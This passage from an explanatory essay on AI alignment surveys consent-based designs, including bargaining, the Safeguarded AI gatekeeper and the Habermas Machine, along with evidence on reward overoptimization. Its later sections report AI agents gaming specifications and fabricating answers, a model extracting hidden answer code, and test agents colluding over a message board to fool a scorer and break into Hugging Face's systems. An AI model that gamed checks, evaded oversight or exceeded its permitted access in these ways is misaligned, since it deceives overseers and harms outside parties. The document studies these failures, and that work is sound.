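In both cases, taking 90 per cent instead of an equal share is worth about 0.26 points, but a party risks more by trying to take it when the total is larger. Suppose a failed attempt starts a conflict that leaves the party with its original 0.5 units. When the total is 1.5, the attempt is worthwhile unless its chance of failure exceeds 59 per cent. When the total is 1,000, an 8 per cent chance of failure is enough to make an equal share the better choice. Drexler concluded that each party does best by aiming for an outcome that looks reasonably fair to the others.

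This conclusion depends heavily on the logarithm. If utility rose in direct proportion to resources, trying for the larger total would be worthwhile unless the chance of failure exceeded 44 per cent. The argument therefore applies better to people than to a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. But even people compete for some things that growth can't multiply, such as social rank. A party with 90 per cent of the resources might also use them to take the rest. Drexler recognised that people object to others' wealth because the wealthy tend to use it at other people's expense, and he hoped that purely defensive technology would reduce this danger.

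The parties also have to believe the growth is coming. In 2018 Drexler thought governments would not yet discuss it seriously, so he suggested preparing draft agreements for them to use once they did.

### What people would want if they knew more

People can misjudge plans, so some designs rely on an improved version of their wishes. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced machine should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The machine would act where these wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

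Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't give each living person a veto. It could override an objection that rests on a factual mistake, such as a farmer's false belief that a new well would dry up his own. But the farmer can't check what a wiser version of himself would say, so if the machine calculated that this version would agree to the flooding of his land, he would have to trust the result. The result might also depend on how the designers chose to improve his wishes, for instance on which facts the machine considered first.

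The mathematician and programmer David Dalrymple has suggested first specifying only what must not happen and leaving this harder problem until later. Someone can protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels, for example, without understanding music.

### Bargaining in the Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out a research programme based on such specifications for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. He called its central idea a gatekeeper. AI systems would help experts write a mathematical model of a system such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of what counts as safe. Another AI system could control the grid only with a proof that, according to the model, its chance of breaking the safety specification was below a set limit. A simple, trusted program would check the proof. If the check failed, a more cautious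 backup system would take over.

One of Dalrymple's example specifications limits the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing, so the default outcome is the machine's inaction. Dalrymple recognised a substantial risk that specifications would not reflect the views of everyone affected. A system could then satisfy its specification perfectly and still harm people nobody had consulted, so he included work on how groups could agree on acceptable risks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for proposals, offered £3.4 million for this and related social research, including bargaining methods for parties with "irreconcilable differences".

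Dalrymple had already explored one such method with Turan, Collins and colleagues, who proposed that a machine predict the effects of each option, ask people what they value and then calculate a bargain. They favoured the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. For each plan, it multiplies together the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement, and it chooses the plan with the largest product. Suppose the three plans that everyone in the town accepts bring these gains:

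| Plan | Farmers | Householders | Factory | Total gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| F | 9 | 1 | 6 | 16 | 54 |

Plan F relieves the shortage most and brings the largest total gain, but the Nash solution is C because householders gain so little from F. The method doesn't require a common scale for everyone's gains, because doubling all the farmers' figures would double every product and leave C's the largest. The method also needs a check that no party loses, since multiplying two losses gives a positive number.

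ARIA has since refocused the programme on cybersecurity and tools for mathematical proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so ARIA had dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised ones. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

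Bargaining among affected parties remains an open research problem in the plan, including when the machine has only partial information about what the parties want. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its planned demonstrations of secure software could show that a program meets its specification, but they will provide little evidence on whether people with conflicting interests can agree on a specification.

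### Counting other people's losses

A machine can also take others' interests into account without asking them. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) does this by changing the reward in reinforcement learning. When the machine finishes its task, it receives an extra reward based on how well others can expect to do afterwards. For instance, a robot cook that used the last of the milk in a shared kitchen would receive less reward if others were likely to want some.

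The machine can't be certain what other people value, so it considers several possibilities and gives each a probability. Alamdari and colleagues offer three ways to turn these into a reward:

1. Take the average of how well the others would do.
2. Use only the worst case among the possibilities.
3. Take an average that counts losses compared with the start but gives no credit for gains.

The third version is closest to requiring a Pareto improvement. Unlike side-effect penalties that count every change, it ignores changes that make nobody worse off. But it penalizes harm without forbidding it, so a large enough reward for the task can still outweigh someone else's loss.

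A "caring coefficient" sets how much each person's welfare counts, and Alamdari and colleagues illustrate its effect with a garden. A machine, Alice and Bob are each trying to reach an exit, and each loses one point per step. Alice also loses 20 points whenever someone walks on her flowers. If the machine gives her welfare no weight, it takes the shortest path, across the garden. If it gives her welfare the same weight as its own, it goes around the garden.

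If it gives Alice ten times that weight, it spends 50 points on a fence, because Bob would otherwise trample the flowers too, and her loss of 20 would now count as 200. The fence forces Bob to take a longer route, and nobody asks for his consent. Under a rule of unanimous consent, he could have refused or asked for something in return.

Because the extra reward comes at the end of the task, a machine that has done damage may gain by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues report that the best strategy still finishes the task in some cases, but not all.

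### Agreements that nobody negotiates

Contractualism is a family of theories in moral philosophy that judge an action by whether people could agree to it under fair conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, applies this idea to AI, arguing that a machine serving many people should follow standards it could justify to each of them on grounds that none could reasonably reject. A person who refuses a plan out of spite doesn't have a reasonable objection, so their refusal wouldn't block it. If the parties fail to agree, the machine could follow the standards they would have agreed to. When a use barely affects outsiders, parties who fail to agree lose only the benefits of cooperation.

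Actual negotiation is slow and expensive, so Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that a machine choose among ways of approximating it. The machine might follow an existing rule, simulate a negotiation or ask the people themselves. It should choose the method with the highest value of

expected mutual benefit − cost of the method,

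where mutual benefit is the product of everyone's gains, as in Nash's solution.

In an invented example, following a rule yields a benefit of 5 and uses resources worth 1, simulating a negotiation yields 9 and uses 3, and asking everyone yields 10 and uses 8. Simulation is best, with a net value of 6. If the benefits were ten times larger and the resources used stayed the same, asking everyone would be best, with a net value of 92 against 87 for simulation.

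Levine and colleagues tested part of this idea on four language models, using 240 written cases about decisions an AI agent might face. In one, an agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research colleague nobody can reach. Following the usual rule gives the right answer in the 120 easy cases, but in the 120 hard ones, breaking it would benefit everyone, including the person it protects.

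Models told to follow rules wrote short answers and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were right almost every time but wrote the longest answers. When Levine and colleagues told the models to choose a method according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, their accuracy and answer length fell between those of the other two approaches.

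Levine and colleagues wrote both the cases and the correct answers, which they defined as those a simulated negotiation would reach. The near-perfect scores therefore show that the models could carry out the method, but not that real people would have agreed with their answers. If a machine may break a rule whenever it predicts consent, its safety depends on the accuracy of its predictions. For example, the absent colleague might have had a reason for protecting the file that no simulation would include.

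### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried using AI to help real people reach agreement. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published a study of the Habermas Machine, which they named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes it as a pair of language models. One writes possible group statements, and the other predicts how strongly people would endorse each one. The process works like this:

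1. The members of a group write their opinions on a political or social question.
2. The machine generates statements and looks for one that it predicts they will widely endorse.
3. The members criticise the statement.
4. The machine uses their criticisms to write a revised statement.

The machine thus runs a search that scores possible statements by predicted agreement. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the main experiment took place in April and May 2023, with a representative sample of 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. More than 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The revised statements also took account of minority views instead of just repeating the majority's.

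This is good evidence that a machine can draft statements at least as acceptable as a human mediator's. It is weaker evidence for a system that gives everyone a veto, because people can prefer one statement to another without accepting either. Agreeing to a statement is also easier than agreeing to a plan. The farmers and the factory might both endorse a sentence about sharing water fairly and still disagree about who should use less. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the machine's aim as "common ground", meaning claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply.

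*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a 2025 criticism by Volpe, who argued that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think that discussion should aim at consensus. One reply is that a debate about values can end in disagreement, but a town has to choose a plan for its water. Even then, the machine could record the remaining objections so that a statement of consensus doesn't hide them.

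Later research suggests that many people may not want to take part, and people who won't take part can't give consent. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which 1,850 Germans judged how useful AI would be for various tasks in public deliberation. They were less willing to join a discussion run by AI, and the reluctance was greatest among people already sceptical of AI. The participants did not see any AI-written statements, so the study measured their expectations of AI mediation rather than its quality.

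Taking part also takes time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that each person delegate this work to an AI representative. This would make it practical to consult far more people, though each would depend on their representative to recognise a plan they would reject.

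### Hold-outs and the cost of bargaining

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that a voting rule requiring more people to agree reduces the losses that a decision can impose on the rest, but makes bargaining longer and more likely to fail. The best rule minimises the combined losses from imposed decisions and from bargaining, and it often requires less than unanimity.

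Suppose ten parties must choose a plan under a rule that requires *k* of them to agree. Let the loss to outvoted parties be (10 − *k*)² and the burden of bargaining be *k*². The last column shows the sum of the two if AI mediators reduced the burden of bargaining by three quarters.

| Parties that must agree | Loss to outvoted parties | Cost of bargaining | Total | Total with cheaper bargaining |
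|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 31.25 |
| 8 | 4 | 64 | 68 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 25 |

With the original difficulty of bargaining, the best rule requires five parties to agree. If bargaining is easier, the best rule requires eight, and requiring unanimity is better than requiring five. AI mediation would therefore strengthen the case for wide agreement, but unanimity would still not be the best rule for every decision. A plan that could kill people justifies a stricter rule than a plan to move a bus stop, because the outvoted parties have more to lose.

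Compensation can also turn a rejected plan into an acceptable one. If a reservoir brings the town a gain of 50 and costs each of ten landowners 3, the town can pay each of them 4 and still come out 10 ahead. However, every landowner can block the project, so each might demand 10. The demands would then total 100, more than the town's gain, and the project would fail even though everyone could have gained from it.

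Searching for alternatives weakens such hold-outs. If the machine finds a second suitable valley, neither group of landowners can block the project alone, and both have reason to ask for less. Only those who control something with no substitute can still hold out.

### The pull of the default outcome

Giving every party a veto protects whatever happens when they fail to agree, even if it is unjust. If the factory already takes more than its share of the river, it can reject every plan that would make it take less. Consent may also mean little when the outcome without a deal would be bad. All three parties reject plan J now, but they might all accept it if the taps were about to run dry. A machine could bring this about by letting the shortage get worse before it made an offer.

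Designers therefore have to choose the default carefully, and Dalrymple's two options have opposite weaknesses. If the default is that the machine does nothing, people are protected from new harm, but existing unfairness remains. The bargaining method he explored with Turan and colleagues uses a "random dictator" as the default, meaning that if the parties can't agree, a lottery picks one of them to decide for everybody. This gives no special advantage to the party that benefits from the present arrangement, but it offers less protection from new harm.

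This can make the veto dangerously weak. Suppose the factory's favourite plan brings it 10 and costs the farmers 30, while the farmers' favourite brings them 10 and the factory nothing. A lottery between the two would leave the farmers with an average loss of 10 and the factory with an average gain of 5. Both would then prefer a third plan that costs the farmers 5 and brings the factory 8. The farmers would accept that loss only because the lottery would be worse for them on average.

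Doing nothing seems the safer default for a machine that might cause serious or irreversible harm. People could still correct the factory's unfair share through a court or an elected council, neither of which needs the factory's consent. But this argument is weaker when doing nothing would be a disaster, because the party that would lose least can then demand the most.

### Private choices and other people's disapproval

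In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with giving people even a small area of private choice. His example involves a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

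If Prude and Lewd may each decide whether to read a book, then nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. Each of the three outcomes is therefore worse than another, so a machine that followed all these principles could not choose any of them.

A veto over changes avoids the circle but disadvantages Lewd. If the default is that nobody reads the book, Prude can reject both alternatives and keep Lewd from reading a book he would enjoy. In a town of thousands, somebody will disapprove of almost any change and could veto it.

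The usual reply is to count only effects on a party's own situation, such as their health, property or water supply. Prude could then not veto Lewd's reading just because he disapproves of it. This works well for many practical decisions, but someone has to define the protected areas before the bargaining begins. Even a system based on consent therefore needs some limits that the parties do not negotiate, such as a rule that people may read what they like, which resembles one of Weld and Etzioni's "don't disturb" constraints. Another reply is that people may give up a right by agreement. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to, although enforcing that agreement would mean policing what both men read.

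### Parties who cannot answer

A reservoir may affect young children, animals and people not yet born, and none of them can accept or reject a plan. If the machine ignores them, the best plan for everyone who can answer may leave the next generation with no groundwater. In the table, omitting the village downstream similarly allows plan F, which the village would reject.

The obvious remedy is for representatives to act for absent parties. Parents decide for their children, and Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise public bodies but not veto their plans. The method of Alamdari and colleagues is another option, because the machine needs only a range of guesses about what the absent party values. Judging each plan by the worst case among those guesses would give that party strong protection. But if the guesses varied widely enough, every plan might look terrible under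 at least one of them, and the machine would have no useful way to choose.

These methods replace a party's consent with a representative's judgement about that party's interests. This objection is less serious when the interest is obvious, such as future people's need for drinkable water, than when the representative has to weigh that need against something else, such as a higher income for people now living in poverty.

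### Consent as something to maximise

A machine that may carry out only accepted plans has an incentive to get its plans accepted, which it could do by finding better plans or by describing bad ones more attractively. BoMAI, the machine in the sealed room, had the same incentive to convince its operator. The veto becomes another proxy score, and a search may find plans that people accept by mistake.

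Suppose each of three parties has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a given harmful plan. If their mistakes are independent, there is a one in a thousand chance that all three accept it. But a machine that proposes a thousand such plans has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. If the parties all rely on the same misleading summary, their mistakes aren't independent, and three approvals may provide little more protection than one.

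Levine and colleagues require agreement to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion. This excludes false consent by definition, but the designers still need a way to detect it. An independent expert can check a claim about water levels, but selective emphasis is harder to detect than an outright lie because every sentence in a persuasive summary may be true.

Designers can reduce the incentive by using separate programs to find plans and to explain them. The first would have no information about what persuades people, and the second would gain nothing from a plan's acceptance. The Habermas Machine already separates these jobs to some extent. It looks for common ground among people who are already informed, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that other systems would have to supply the information. Limiting the number of proposals would also help, as would letting each party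 choose its own adviser. The town could carry out a plan in stages, so that people could withdraw their consent after seeing the first results. This wouldn't protect them from a plan whose worst effects come last or can't be reversed.

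## Evidence on whether harder search brings more harmful means

A search can exploit any imperfect test, including a rule of consent. How much this matters depends on how often a harder search exploits the test instead of producing better work. Researchers can measure this in language models by having the same model generate more answers or reason for longer.

The main views lead to different predictions. If unrestricted search is dangerous by default, harmful means should become more common as the search gets harder, at least when the score leaves out something people care about. If Drexler is right about bounded services, harder optimisation should improve the work, provided that the task is narrow and the score penalises the use of resources. Those who want machines to settle for good enough expect harder search to improve results up to some point and cause damage beyond it.

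When a machine breaks rules to reach its goal, harder search is only one possible cause. The score may measure the goal so poorly that even a weak search would exploit it. Or earlier training may have rewarded similar conduct, so the machine tries forbidden means early in its search. An experiment can separate these causes only if it varies one and holds the other two fixed, and few experiments do.

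### Drawing many answers and keeping the best

In best-of-*n* sampling, a system draws *n* answers from a language model, scores each with a proxy and keeps the highest-scoring one. The proxy is often a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer. Raising *n* makes the system search harder without changing the model or the proxy.

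Suppose that one answer in ten is good. One in a thousand is bad, but the proxy ranks it above all the good ones. The rest are poor, and the proxy ranks them at the bottom. If the system draws *n* answers, it ends up with a good one when the draws include at least one good answer and no bad ones. The probability of this is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup> − 0.899<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Answers drawn | Chance of a good answer | Chance of an overrated bad answer |
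|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 50 | 95% | 5% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

A developer who checked the proxy on a few hundred ordinary answers could easily miss the flaw.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a curve of this shape in GPT-3 series models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train proxies of different sizes. As *n* grew, the gold score of the chosen answers rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

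They found that a simple formula fits the gain in the gold score:

gain = *d* × (α − β*d*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain is largest at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at 1.00 when *n* is about 147, then falls to 0.95 at 1,000 answers, 0.66 at 60,000, and zero at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, so they tested it on results they had not seen.

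Better proxies delayed the damage, and both larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Making the answering model larger had less effect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable model exploits a given proxy faster, though the comparison covers only two sizes.

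Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus an independent error, and the true value and the error follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy then has an expected true value 2 points above average. Harder selection raises the expected true value by less than it raises the proxy score, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues therefore infer that another kind of error was involved. Rare, large errors in an answer's favour, like those in the table above, would be enough.

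### When more answers stop helping

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how far a search can go with an imperfect proxy. They measure the proxy's error, ε, on the model's ordinary answers, and define a number *C* that says how unusual the good answers are. If one ordinary answer in a hundred is good, and an ideal method would always choose among those, *C* is 100. They prove that any method will, in some cases, fall short of the ideal by at least

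¼ × √(*C* × ε²).

With *C* = 100 and ε = 0.04, the shortfall is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error of 0.04 is an average over all the answers, so if the proxy is exactly right about the 99 ordinary answers, it can be wrong by 0.4 about the good one. Extra computation cannot remove this loss, because the proxy lacks the necessary information.

Best-of-*n* can come close to this limit if the designer chooses *n* well and the model already gives good answers often enough. Past a critical value of *n*, its performance provably gets worse. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that accepts or rejects answers at random, with odds that depend on their scores, and penalises large departures from the model's ordinary behaviour. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, best-of-*n* first raised the model's accuracy and then lowered it as the number of answers grew, while the alternative's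 accuracy did not decline.

The alternative stays safe because it stops optimizing the proxy score after a certain point, so it resembles quantilizers and early stopping. The designer sets that point and has to judge how far to trust the proxy.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-*n*. It proposes hedging, which means tuning the strength of selection so that the system does not rely too much on high scores that may be misleading. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K, along with another cautious method whose accuracy kept improving as the number of candidate answers grew. The damage therefore comes from always taking the candidate with the highest score, and drawing more candidates does not have to make the result worse.

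Collecting more human judgements also helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true gain that each allowed. In all ten settings, it fitted this peak with the formula *a* + *b*√(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase in *M*, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln *M*) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

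These experiments isolate the effect of search well, because the model and the proxy stay the same while *n* changes. They support the view that more search improves answers up to a point and then makes them worse. But the system in these tests only chooses among written answers, so it has no harmful means available, and the worst it can do is pick a bad answer.

### Reasoning for longer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers can control roughly how many. Adding steps changes the search less cleanly than drawing more answers does, because the model may use the extra steps to check its work or reconsider a bad idea as well as to find new candidates.

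*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests as they reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also caused little decline on tasks that other researchers had collected because larger models did worse on them. The paper then assembled five main tasks and 15 safety-related ones to look for conditions in which longer reasoning lowers performance, and found some. Because these tasks were chosen to find failures, the results show that longer reasoning can hurt performance but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

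Training can change how longer reasoning affects accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. Before training in reasoning, accuracy fell sharply as reasoning grew longer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy fluctuated without clearly improving. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose steadily with length to a peak of 76.5 per cent. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1 per cent, with much shorter reasoning.

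This gain is small and the task is harmless, but the same extra steps helped or hurt depending on what the model had learned to do with them. A single curve of performance against reasoning length is therefore weak evidence about search in general.

### Rule-breaking in office work and coding

Other studies look for misconduct directly. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues demonstrated it in reasoning models playing chess, and Malmqvist did so with tic-tac-toe. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, wanted evidence from more than one toy game. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend:

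- In a data-entry task, the file describing one job is empty, but the checking program tests only whether every answer has the right format. A model can pass by inventing a summary of an article it has never seen.
- In a sales task, the model has not met its quarterly quota and can reach it only by recording invalid sales.
- In a coding task, one of the tests expects a wrong result, so only a program written to satisfy the faulty test can pass them all.
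- In a customer-service task, the model can share the link for rating its work with friendly customers and leave it out for angry ones.

Every leading model tested exploited the score at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 least often. Developers have since released newer versions of these models, so the ranking may no longer hold.

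Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied the effect of search by running six models at low and high reasoning effort, which for several models meant budgets of 2,480 and 16,000 tokens. All six exploited the score more often at high effort, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced misconduct. With more effort, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. The Claude models were at or near their worst when they did not reason at all.

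That evidence only weakly supports the claim that harder search brings more harmful means. If exploiting the score always required a long search, the Claude models should have behaved best without reasoning. Models seem to find some shortcuts immediately, and further reasoning may lead them to reject those shortcuts.

Training had a clearer effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had used reinforcement learning to train the first model to reason, which produced the second. This training mostly rewards correct solutions to mathematics and coding problems that a computer can check. The second model exploited the score more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 43 per cent in non-coding settings and by 301 per cent in coding settings.

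Some of this increase may reflect greater ability, since the untrained models sometimes could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The comparison shows that training to reason matters, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning. They had no access to the training of the leading commercial models.

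Simple instructions helped. In the data-entry task, telling models that they could skip a job they could not do cut invented answers to 7 per cent for Grok 4 and below 3 per cent for the other models. Forbidding the specific exploit brought invalid sales close to zero. Both instructions worked less well in coding. The ban also requires designers to know the exploit in advance, as does banning harmful plans one at a time.

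### A measurement that depends on cheating

Rule-breaking can also make a model's capability hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

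The estimate depends on what METR does with the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, and it does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

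The first and last figures differ by a factor of at least 24, so an evaluator who looked only at the score would greatly overestimate what the model can do within the rules. The gap also suggests how much training on such a score might unintentionally reward cheating. But METR did not vary how long the model reasoned or compare versions with different training, so its result does not explain why the model cheated so often.

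### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their task was ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves its success by retrieving hidden data, called a flag, from the target program. The instructions allowed it to use only the specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other.

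Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to attack through the intended flaw. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and while looking they found a way to leave each other messages.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. According to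 METR, about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging which model was more prone to misconduct would also require knowing how many agents were running on each. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

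OpenAI's technical report concludes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the program that would score them. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would read a record of their work and disqualify any flag they had obtained improperly. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool the scorer.

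METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The system classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR did not check these classifications closely and considers the two motives often hard to tell apart. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, for its analysis and could not rule out that the model had given a misleading picture.

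The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had already worked out. METR also found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway, reasoning that it would be useful or would help the other agents. Some even risked their own chances of passing to gather information for the group. This does not look like the behaviour of an agent maximising only its own score.

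OpenAI discovered the break-in late, despite several earlier warnings. During training in May, agents had begun leaving notes for one another. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run where agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, so OpenAI shut it down and blocked the routes the agents had used. It resumed testing on 7 July.

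The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI investigated after a new alert on 19 July, and on 20 July it connected its own agents to the attack. Most of those agents had stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Wiener had warned in 1960 that operators might notice such a problem too late.

### More search, a poor score or the wrong training

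OpenAI offers evidence for all three explanations of the incident. It gave the agents different amounts of reasoning, some far beyond what its customers can buy, and agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to take part in the message board. This fits the view that harder search leads to worse means. But an agent that works for longer also has more time to come across a board that others have built, so the result cannot show how many agents would have reached the same point alone. By sharing discoveries, the group also searched much harder than any single agent did, even if no agent's own limits had changed.

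The impossible tasks suggest a fault in the test. They made up 22 per cent of ExploitGym but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. If a task has no permitted solution, every attempt that passes must break the rules, and a search that discards failures can end only when the agent cheats or gives up.

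Impossible tasks do not explain why the agents did not give up. In the data-entry experiment, most models skipped the impossible job once they had permission, but OpenAI's models rarely abandoned an ExploitGym task. A stricter scorer would not necessarily have prevented the attack either, because the agents already assumed that the scorer was strict and tried to get around it.

For the third explanation, OpenAI looked back through its training runs. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its own outputs with those of a hidden original. The agent got access to the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. In another, the interface had no way to change the time on a social media post, so an agent gave itself control of the computer to do it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during part of a training run that contributed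 to the internal model. The rate at which agents shared information they should not have also rose sharply.

These trends make it plausible that training taught the agents to look beyond their permitted tools. They do not prove it, because training also makes a model more capable, and so better at probing, even if nothing rewards the probing itself. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

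OpenAI later tested how often models attacked systems outside their task when run with the software and standing instructions it uses for customers, which tell the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate with the lighter instructions used for research. The tasks were still from ExploitGym, so a poor test and persistent search do not lead to such attacks under all conditions. However, the customer software differs from the research setup in more than its instructions, so it is unclear which change reduced the attacks.

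A better experiment would train two copies of a model on the same problems and reward rule-breaking solutions in only one copy. Researchers could then give both copies solvable and impossible tasks, with short and long limits on reasoning. If the copy that was never rewarded for breaking rules still broke them more often as its reasoning limit rose, even on solvable tasks, that would be strong evidence that search itself leads to harmful means. Outside researchers could run this experiment on a small open model, but only the developers can run it on the models that worry people most.

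## Evidence on whether present systems stop

A machine that uses harmful methods does less damage if it stops in time, whatever led it to use them. A language model may fail to stop because it never settles on an answer. It may also continue after someone has told it to stop.

### Questions with no answer

Universal search runs forever if a problem has no solution. Fan, Li and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in language models in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025). They took maths questions with exactly one correct answer and removed a fact needed to find it. For example, a question might ask how far someone runs in a week without giving the length of each run. The right response is to point out the missing fact and stop. The table shows the results for 582 primary-school questions.

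| Model | Tokens on the original question | Tokens with a fact missing | Responses that pointed out the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
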